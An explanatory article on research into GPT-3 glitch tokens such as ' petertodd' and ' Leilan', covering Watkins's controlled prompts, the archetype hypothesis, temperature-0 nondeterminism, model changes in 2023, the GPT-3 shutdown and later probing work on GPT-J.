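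### Artificial intelligence and the controls

Watkins's best-controlled results all come from text-davinci-003. He noticed that the model often linked ' petertodd' with powerful AI systems. To check this, he asked it the same questions about "petertogg", an invented name that looks similar, and about ' gmaxwell', a glitch token with a related origin.

| Prompt | Theme counted | ' petertodd' | "petertogg" | ' gmaxwell' |
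|---|---|---|---|---|
| What do you get when you cross it with language? | AI | about 35% | about 4% | 6% |
| Tell me something reassuring about it | AI | about 15% | none | none |
| What if it steered human civilisation? | AI or algorithms | almost 60% | about 4% | about 4% |

In the last test, almost 25% of the ' petertodd' completions mentioned Ultron, while none of the control completions did. The differences are large, and neither the wording of the questions nor the look of the name can explain them.

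The controls don't rule out the possibility that text-davinci-003 would write about AI when prompted with any token it had learned almost nothing about. Such a token would have been a better comparison than ' gmaxwell', which the model had learned something about.

' Leilan' was also linked to AI in text-davinci-003. When Watkins asked what kind of technology the model would associate with the name, 62% of 250 completions mentioned AI. In davinci-instruct-beta, 3.2% mentioned AI or robotics. He reports no control for this test, and asking about technology makes such answers more likely.

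### From anti-hero to hero

Watkins also had the three models complete a sentence, at temperature 0, saying what ' petertodd' was the archetype of. Both davinci and davinci-instruct-beta completed it with the anti-hero, and text-davinci-003 with the hero. He concluded that RLHF had reversed the token's meaning, because a hostile character had to become helpful and polite.

That may be right, but the comparison can't establish it, because text-davinci-003 did not come from davinci and the hero could have been there before any RLHF. The informative comparison would have been with text-davinci-003's base model, code-davinci-002, which Watkins mentions as having its own kind of ' petertodd' behavior but leaves out of the study. The result also rests on temperature-0 completions of a single prompt, and completions for this token could vary even at that setting.

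The contrast did recur when Watkins put both names in one prompt. In the davinci-instruct-beta completions he quotes, ' Leilan' and ' petertodd' are often twin deities of light and dark who once lived in harmony. In those from text-davinci-003, they are often allies. He had ChatGPT, running GPT-4, summarize a large set of these stories. In the summary the contrast was less clear, since the pair could be lovers, siblings or rivals, and ' petertodd' was not always hostile.

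### Learned archetypes or ordinary associations

By January 2024 Watkins had what he called an "admittedly vague" hypothesis. He proposed that GPT-3 had picked up two figures familiar from the psychology of Carl Jung: a mixture of the Shadow and the Trickster, and the Great Mother. Each would correspond to a direction in the space of embeddings, and the two tokens would happen to point roughly along those directions. The usual measure of how well an embedding e lines up with a direction d is the cosine similarity:

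cos(e, d) = e · d / (|e| |d|)

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. A token aligned with the Shadow direction would make whatever the model wrote darker. Watkins compared this to the effect of steering vectors, lists of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal state to push its output towards a theme such as weddings or anger.

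Watkins could not measure the alignment because he didn't have GPT-3's embeddings. He had some indirect evidence from GPT-J. ChatGPT had matched tokens to the 22 main Tarot cards, and he easily trained linear probes (simple classifiers that look for directions) to reproduce the matches. But he had also found directions for words ending in "ing" and for European cities, and he suspected that characters from Shakespeare or *The Simpsons* would work almost as well as the Tarot. If nearly any grouping has a direction, finding one for an archetype doesn't show that the archetype has a special place in the model.

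The two tokens' nearest neighbours in GPT-J give the hypothesis little support. mwatkins describes those of ' petertodd' as "pretty innocuous". The nearest to ' Leilan', excluding the glitch tokens that are close to everything, is ' Metatron', the name of an angel who fights beside Leilan in fan fiction about *Puzzle & Dragons*.

*Exploring the petertodd / Leilan duality in GPT-2 and GPT-J* later asked three smaller models what the two "archetypes" represented, 250 times per prompt at temperature 1, and had newer AI models summarize the answers. One summary of GPT-2's answers associated ' Leilan' with tradition and ' petertodd' with practical innovation, and called them "complementary rather than antagonistic". The prompt had already told the models that these were archetypes, so its wording may have contributed to even this mild contrast.

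Ordinary associations could explain much of the same output. The suspected source for ' petertodd' is the quarrels over Bitcoin. Maxwell wrote that he and Todd had both been harassed and defamed on Reddit. If the name ' petertodd' appeared only a few times in a model's training data, and mostly in abuse, the model could have learned to follow it with more abuse.

Maxwell guessed that the tokens were faulty because someone had filtered the abusive comments out before training. If so, those comments can't have taught the model that ' petertodd' was a villain, unless the filter missed some of them. A comparison with ' gmaxwell' would help, since Maxwell describes the same attacks on both men. Watkins reports that ' gmaxwell' produced many completions about cryptocurrency and technology in his text-davinci-003 controls, but he gives no corresponding character counts for davinci-instruct-beta.

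One reader of *′ petertodd’’s last stand* searched for prompts that made GPT-2 likely to write ' petertodd'. The continuations looked like technical chat about Bitcoin, mentioning blocks and proof of work. This suggests that GPT-2's training data, at least, included the name in ordinary discussion among developers.

What the models wrote about ' Leilan' has several possible sources. Most characters in *Puzzle & Dragons* have the names of gods, and Watkins found two pieces of fan fiction from 2015 in which Leilan fights Satan. Tell Leilan is an archaeological site in Syria, once a Mesopotamian city where people would have worshipped Ishtar. Mesopotamia appears in 87% of text-davinci-003's archetype completions, which fits the site well, but in only 1% of davinci-instruct-beta's. The site is therefore a poor explanation for davinci-instruct-beta's completions, though a model could have learned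 the connection with goddesses without mentioning the region.

Watkins himself cites the Bitcoin quarrels, the game and the site as likely reasons the embeddings ended up where they did, so he and the sceptics largely agree about the causes. They disagree about whether the model also had ready-made archetypes for the tokens to point to. None of his samples can show whether it did or had only learned a handful of associations.

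### Would any stray vector do the same?

A third reading is that a model given an under-trained token still has to continue the text, and might produce a consistent character that has nothing to do with the token's history. This reading doesn't require the model to have learned any associations with the token.

A commenter on the April 2023 post proposed testing this by replacing ' petertodd' with a "virtual token", an arbitrary point in embedding space, and running the same prompts again. If many such points produced equally vivid villains or goddesses, the two names would not be special. Nobody outside OpenAI could do this with GPT-3, because the API accepted only text. Other readers suggested using a large open model, where one can feed in random embeddings directly or add a new token and leave it untrained.

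The closest experiment is *Mapping the semantic void*, in which Watkins had GPT-J define points in embedding space that did not belong to any token. Very close to the centroid, GPT-J always gave the definition "a person who is not a member of a group". Farther out, the definitions involved power and authority, then royalty, exclusion, transgression and holes, and later many small, round or sharp objects. Arbitrary points can therefore produce recurring themes, some of them faintly sinister.

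However, these were short dictionary definitions from a different model, and they contain nothing as specific as Satan or a moon goddess. Readers also suspected that the prompt had created some of the pattern. The contrast between ' petertodd' and ' Leilan' rules out the simplest version of the idea, that every stray vector makes the output dark. Each vector may still have its own fixed effect.

### Selective reading

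Watkins tried many prompts and quoted the striking results, so the stories about twin deities, the one-line descriptions of ' petertodd' as a black hole or a parasite, and the references to entropy are hand-picked. He concluded that davinci and davinci-instruct-beta strongly associate ' petertodd' with entropy, but he gives a list of examples rather than a count, and one of the examples comes from prompts about the tentacles of ' petertodd'. The sentence about a "world of madness" that began the investigation was also one completion among many.

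When a reader raised this problem about the GPT-J definitions, mwatkins replied that he was "well aware of the danger of pareidolia", the tendency to see meaningful patterns in noise. He said he had run hundreds of those experiments and had seen the theme of holes turn up in small numbers everywhere. He was less sure about ' Leilan', and wrote in *′ petertodd’’s last stand* that it "remains to be decided" how far he had succumbed to pareidolia.

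His published logs are a better answer than either remark. He suggested that others run sentiment analysis, an automatic measurement of emotional tone, on the unselected completions for some of the animal tales. *The ‘ petertodd’ phenomenon* does not include such an analysis.

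## How the model changed in 2023 and was shut down

In 2023, someone online suggested that Rumbelow and Watkins had made up their results. Watkins was not worried, because anyone could check by sending the same prompts to davinci-instruct-beta at temperature 0. After OpenAI announced that it would shut the model down, he decided to make screen recordings of the best-known completions. *′ petertodd’’s last stand* reports that when he entered the prompts again in late 2023, some of the completions had changed.

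| Token to repeat | Early 2023 | Late 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| '?????-?????-' | The insult, every time | The correct string in 97 of 100 runs, the insult in 3 |
| ' petertodd' ("immediately!") | "NOTHING IS FAIR IN THIS WORLD OF MADNESS!" in about half of runs, otherwise "N" and endless small n's | "NOTHING IS FAIRE NOW THAT IS NOTHING IS FAIRE NOW THAT", repeated without end, in about half of runs, otherwise "N" and endless small n's |

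Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, had also demonstrated the early insult on YouTube, so Watkins is not the only source for it. The correct repetitions surprised Watkins. He and Rumbelow had at first called such tokens "unspeakable", and he had concluded that the model could not write this one.

The three remaining insults suggest that the change in the model may have been small. At temperature 0, a completion can appear in 3 runs out of 100 only if its score is almost equal to the usual completion's at the first token where they differ. A slight shift in the model's scores could therefore have reduced the insult from every run to almost none. This can't be confirmed from Watkins's record, because he traced the insult using a prompt with one line break, while the actual completions began with two.

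### One letter at temperature 0

The ' petertodd' sentence shows the effect of a near-tie more clearly. Watkins took the spelled-out text up to "NOTHING IS FAIR", where the old and new completions part, and added it to the prompt. He then recorded the five highest-scoring next tokens:

| Next token | Recorded score | Probability | Watkins's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 'E' | −1.6255 | 19.7% | 27.2% |
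| 'I' | −1.6530 | 19.1% | 26.4% |
| 'T' | −1.9575 | 14.1% | 19.5% |
| Line break | −1.9781 | 13.8% | 19.1% |
| 'N' | −2.8679 | 5.7% | 7.8% |

Watkins labels the scores logits, but they behave like log-probabilities, the logarithms of the actual probabilities. If so, each token's probability is exp(score), shown in the third column. His own estimates are higher because they leave out every token below the top five. A log-probability is the logit minus a constant shared by all tokens, so the gap between two tokens' scores is the same whether the scores are logits or log-probabilities.

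The gap between the scores of 'E' and 'I' is 0.0275. If the score of 'E' comes out 0.02 lower in the next run and the score of 'I' 0.01 higher, 'I' leads by 0.0025, so the software picks 'I' and the rest of the completion builds on that letter. Watkins saw the two letters change places between runs. The model stopped spelling and wrote "Nothing is fair" after 'E', but went on to spell "IN THIS WORLD" after 'I'. The two completions appeared about equally often.

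In a footnote, Watkins attributes this kind of variation to the temperature. The formula for the probabilities divides by T, so the software has to replace 0 with a very small positive number, which leaves the second token some chance of being chosen. For these two letters, the odds in favour of 'E' would be exp(0.0275 / T), or about 16 to 1 at T = 0.01 and about 900 billion to 1 at T = 0.001. A very small temperature therefore cannot produce an even split.

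A commenter on the post corrected him, having repeated the same API call at temperature 0. The model always wrote the token with the highest log-probability, but the log-probabilities differed slightly from call to call. This matches what Watkins saw with 'E' and 'I', and his appendix also suggests rounding as the cause.

Computers store numbers with limited precision, so rounding can make the result of a sum depend on the order of addition. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with the numbers 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. In BF16, a common 16-bit format, the next number after 1 is about 1.0078. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, and adding 1 to that rounds up to 1.0078. Adding 1 to 0.0016 first rounds down to 1, and adding 0.0027 then rounds down to 1 again.

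A model's scores come from very long sums of this kind. Servers process several users' requests together in a batch. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that fast GPU programs choose the order of their sums according to the shape of the calculation, so a request's result can depend on what else is in the batch. Willison (2025) quotes the AI company Thinking Machines Lab as saying that nearly all such services give varying answers mainly because server load, and therefore batch size, changes.

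These effects are easily large enough to account for the case of 'E' and 'I'. In one example from Yuan and colleagues, "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91% in one run, but "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64% in another run of the same question. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) found that in four open models the variation is large for probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 and much smaller near 0 or 1. The probabilities of both letters are in the range where it is large. These measurements come from newer models, and GPT-3's servers may have used different number formats, but the mechanism is the same.

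### Retrained, or run differently?

Variation between runs doesn't explain why the mix of completions had changed by the end of the year. Watkins inferred that OpenAI had trained davinci-instruct-beta further, and thought that the changes to its parameters were small. As evidence, he rebuilt the old sentence one token at a time from the late-2023 model. Five times he had to choose a token other than the most likely one, but the token he needed was always among the top three.

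His reconstruction is a weak measure of how much the model had changed. He left out the quotation mark that opened the original completion, and small changes like that could alter this model's output completely. The appendix also has no scores from January 2023 to compare with the later ones. At the final exclamation mark, for instance, the late-2023 model gave a line break a probability of 33% and the exclamation mark 20%. Ordinary rounding noise would rarely close a gap that wide, but the missing quotation mark could have caused it.

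Watkins presents the change as unexplained and cites no statement from OpenAI about it. He thought it unlikely that the company had retrained the model because of glitch tokens, since it had bigger concerns. He also wondered why it would spend resources on an outdated model at all, which is a good reason to doubt that it retrained the model. Another commenter suggested that OpenAI had changed the hardware or software running the model.

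Yuan and colleagues' experiments make that suggestion plausible. They ran models with unchanged weights at temperature 0 on two types of GPU, with two or four GPUs and three batch sizes, and got different answers. A permanent move to other hardware could shift the scores in a consistent direction, which would be enough to change the result of a near-tie. OpenAI could also have pointed the name davinci-instruct-beta at a different snapshot. The published outputs fit all of these possibilities, and a change in how OpenAI ran the model seems at least as likely as retraining.

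Watkins also asked why OpenAI would update a model after deciding to retire it. But he knew only that the model changed between his tests in early and late 2023, so the change may have come before OpenAI announced the retirement.

### ChatGPT's sudden immunity

ChatGPT had changed much earlier and more abruptly. On 14 February 2023, at the height of interest in glitch tokens, it began repeating ' SolidGoldMagikarp' correctly, and its poems about ' petertodd' became bland. Watkins and others assumed that OpenAI had patched an embarrassing fault.

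He later came to think that OpenAI had replaced the model with one that used a different vocabulary. The new vocabulary, cl100k_base, has about 100,000 tokens. ' SolidGoldMagikarp' is not one of them, so the tokenizer splits it into several ordinary tokens, which a model can copy like any other text. This change would remove the fault without anyone trying to fix it.

OpenAI's documents are consistent with this account but don't confirm it. The 13 February 2023 entry in *ChatGPT release notes* announces that paying users would get a faster version, formerly called "Turbo", by default, and that OpenAI had updated the free version to serve more users. It doesn't mention the vocabulary or glitch tokens. Soon afterwards, *Introducing ChatGPT and Whisper APIs* offered developers gpt-3.5-turbo, which *How to count tokens with Tiktoken* lists under cl100k_base. The dates and the name "Turbo" make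 the new vocabulary a much better explanation than a patch aimed at a few strange strings.

One of the old tokens, ' davidjl', is also a single token in the new vocabulary. It comes from the name of a prolific poster on r/counting. GPT-4, which uses the new vocabulary, still failed on it. In June 2023, Willison noted that GPT-4 treated it as "jndl", "jspb" or "JDL". Watkins found that the model often stalled after the opening quotation mark, and commenters could still reproduce the fault in January 2024.

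Watkins guesses that this name survived because its owner had posted more often than anyone else on the forum. That would make sense if the text used to build the new vocabulary still included some of the forum, but only enough for the most common name to get its own token. The new vocabulary also introduced new glitch tokens. One commenter reported that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 treated ' ForCanBeConverted' as different words in different contexts, such as "impossible" or "innovate".

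### The shutdown

In *GPT-4 API general availability*, published on 6 July 2023, OpenAI announced that it would shut down the GPT-3 models on 4 January 2024. It recommended gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct as the replacement for davinci-instruct-beta and text-davinci-003, and davinci-002 as the replacement for base davinci. The company wanted to use its computing capacity better and to concentrate on its newer chat interface, which already accounted for 97% of its GPT API usage.

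*Deprecations*, OpenAI's running list of retired models, omits davinci-instruct-beta from its tables for that date. But the announcement and a reminder email both mention the model. A developer posted the email on OpenAI's forum under the title *PSA* a week before the shutdown.

The shutdown came later for some customers of Microsoft, which also sold access to OpenAI's models. According to Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI Service deprecated models*, customers who had set up text-davinci-003 there before 6 July 2023 could keep using it until 14 June 2024. Microsoft applied the same dates to a group of GPT-3 models.

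OpenAI called gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct a "drop-in replacement". That was reasonable for most software, since the model accepted the same kind of request and OpenAI had trained it similarly to text-davinci-003. But it was useless for studying GPT-3's glitch tokens because it used the cl100k_base vocabulary, as listed in *OpenAI 言語モデルごとのエンコーディング一覧*, a Japanese table of OpenAI's vocabularies. A copy of OpenAI's tokenizer code hosted by the genetics project GeneNetwork assigns davinci-002 the same vocabulary.

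A researcher could still type ' petertodd' into either model, but the model would never receive the token that had caused the strange output. A normal answer would therefore not be evidence about the old fault, and any strange answer would have to have another cause.

OpenAI later scheduled both replacements for shutdown on 28 September 2026 and the main versions of GPT-4 for 23 October. By mid-November, its list of upcoming shutdowns no longer included them, which suggests that they are gone too.

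### The ' Leilan' interviews

Watkins spent the last weeks of access collecting the model's output. He already had megabytes of dark ' petertodd' text, which he had hoped would alarm people enough to help slow the development of language models, and he now wanted a similar amount about ' Leilan'. He thought that if GPT-3 really had learned a mother-goddess archetype, this text might help researchers find the direction for that archetype in later models that had no such token pointing to it.

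Watkins produced the text through automated interviews. GPT-4 played a warm and curious podcast host and wrote each question. His program added the question to the transcript, followed by the name ' Leilan' and a colon, and sent the transcript to davinci, davinci-instruct-beta or text-davinci-003, which wrote the answer. The program then returned the transcript to GPT-4 for the next question. When the transcript grew too long for the models to process, the program replaced part of the middle with a note about "corrupted text". The interview ended when GPT-4 judged that the answers had been repetitive, uncooperative or incoherent for at least three questions. In some later interviews, GPT-4 played an art therapist or a "utopiographer".

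The result was more than 6,000 pages, which Watkins later organised into a public file of 600 transcripts, sorted by interview format, temperature and model. Base davinci mostly produced poetic proclamations and sometimes switched to Tibetan, Arabic or made-up languages. davinci-instruct-beta wrote in a similar style but tended to end the conversation. text-davinci-003 kept going indefinitely, giving sober advice about compassion and harmony.

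The transcripts are weak evidence about the token because every interview began with an introduction describing ' Leilan' as an entity that had surfaced in an AI model in 2026 and might be an archetype learned from human culture. The introduction linked the name to "the divine feminine, lunar goddesses, compassion, beauty, grace", and the host's first turn quoted a poem that called her a goddess. When the model later described itself as "a fragment of your culture that has emerged into physical existence", it was largely repeating the prompt.

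Watkins chose this design to amplify a pattern he believed he had already seen, and he accepted that the format would produce interesting text even without a glitch token. He used GPT-4 as the interviewer partly so that nobody could accuse a human of asking leading questions, but this does little to help because the answer was already in the introduction.

He made one comparison soon after the shutdown, running the same program with GPT-3.5 models, which split ' Leilan' into ordinary tokens. He found that the character "noticeably disintegrated". But those models were also trained differently from GPT-3, so the difference in tokens may not explain the change. A better test would have given the same GPT-3 models the same introduction with an invented name in place of ' Leilan'. The transcripts are still useful as a record of how the three models wrote in this role.

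### Closed models and open ones

In *′ petertodd’’s last stand*, Watkins asked OpenAI for limited research access to GPT-3 or, if that was impractical, for its token embeddings. He argued that GPT-2 and GPT-J were not deep enough to show some of the effects reliably, and that GPT-4's base model was unavailable.

One of these effects appeared when Watkins asked the models factual questions in capital letters separated by hyphens. Given "THE CAPITAL OF CANADA IS" in this form, text-davinci-003 could generally spell out the correct answer, but davinci and davinci-instruct-beta tended to drift into long strings of pronounceable nonsense, which he compared to speaking in tongues.

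One commenter replied that he should stop relying on a company's goodwill and switch to a large open model such as Llama 2 70B, whose weights nobody could change or withdraw. Researchers could create their own glitch tokens in that model and study those instead. The commenter thought begging for access was unsustainable, even if it worked once more.

The events of 2023 support this advice. Watkins and Rumbelow had chosen davinci-instruct-beta partly because they expected it to stay the same, but by the end of the year they could no longer reproduce their most famous results. However, researchers can't use open models to find out what GPT-3 had learned about ' petertodd' or ' Leilan', since that depended on GPT-3's own training text. With the embedding table, the smaller of his two requests, Watkins could have measured how close the two tokens were to each other and to their neighbours.

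OpenAI doesn't mention research access to GPT-3 or a release of its weights in either its announcement or its list of retired models. Its current policy says some developers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity after a model is shut down, but doesn't say whether this has ever applied to GPT-3. Later writing about the two names has used other material. *Exploring the petertodd / Leilan duality in GPT-2 and GPT-J* studied them in smaller models, and Prideaux's *Glitchcraft* retold the story in 2025.

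Watkins could continue some of the work on GPT-J. The spelled-out sentences had made him wonder how a model that processes whole tokens can spell them. He and another researcher, Joseph Bloom, trained linear probes on GPT-J's embeddings. The probes identified a token's first letter with more than 97% accuracy across 44,634 tokens made up of English letters. They then moved the embedding of ' broccoli' away from the direction for a first letter B. With some qualifications, GPT-J began to give the word a different first letter, which suggests that the model uses these directions when it spells.

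The spelling mistakes were harder to explain. GPT-3 had spelled ' align' as "ALINE" and 'Indeed' as "INDEAD", as if spelling by sound, and GPT-J made similar mistakes. Watkins suggested that the models might have learned this from rhyming poetry and song lyrics. Commenters offered a simpler explanation, that people often misspell words this way and the training text is full of such mistakes. One proposed correcting the spelling in the training text and checking whether the effect disappeared, which would require training a new model.

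The same work led to the experiments in which GPT-J defined points that belonged to no token. Watkins had first asked GPT-J to define ' broccoli', to check that it still recognised the word after he had moved the word's embedding. In the later definitions, he noticed that animals began to appear at a distance of about 1.2 from the centroid and plants at about 2.4. Very few definitions mentioned modern technology.

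Watkins expected GPT-3 to have a similar pattern but could not test this without its embeddings. Some readers thought that layer normalisation might explain much of the pattern. In this step, the model rescales its internal numbers to a standard size, so beyond a certain distance, moving a point farther out in the same direction changes little. There was also a suspicion that the prompt had created the pattern. Watkins found that few other wordings gave usable definitions, but those that did gave almost the same definitions.
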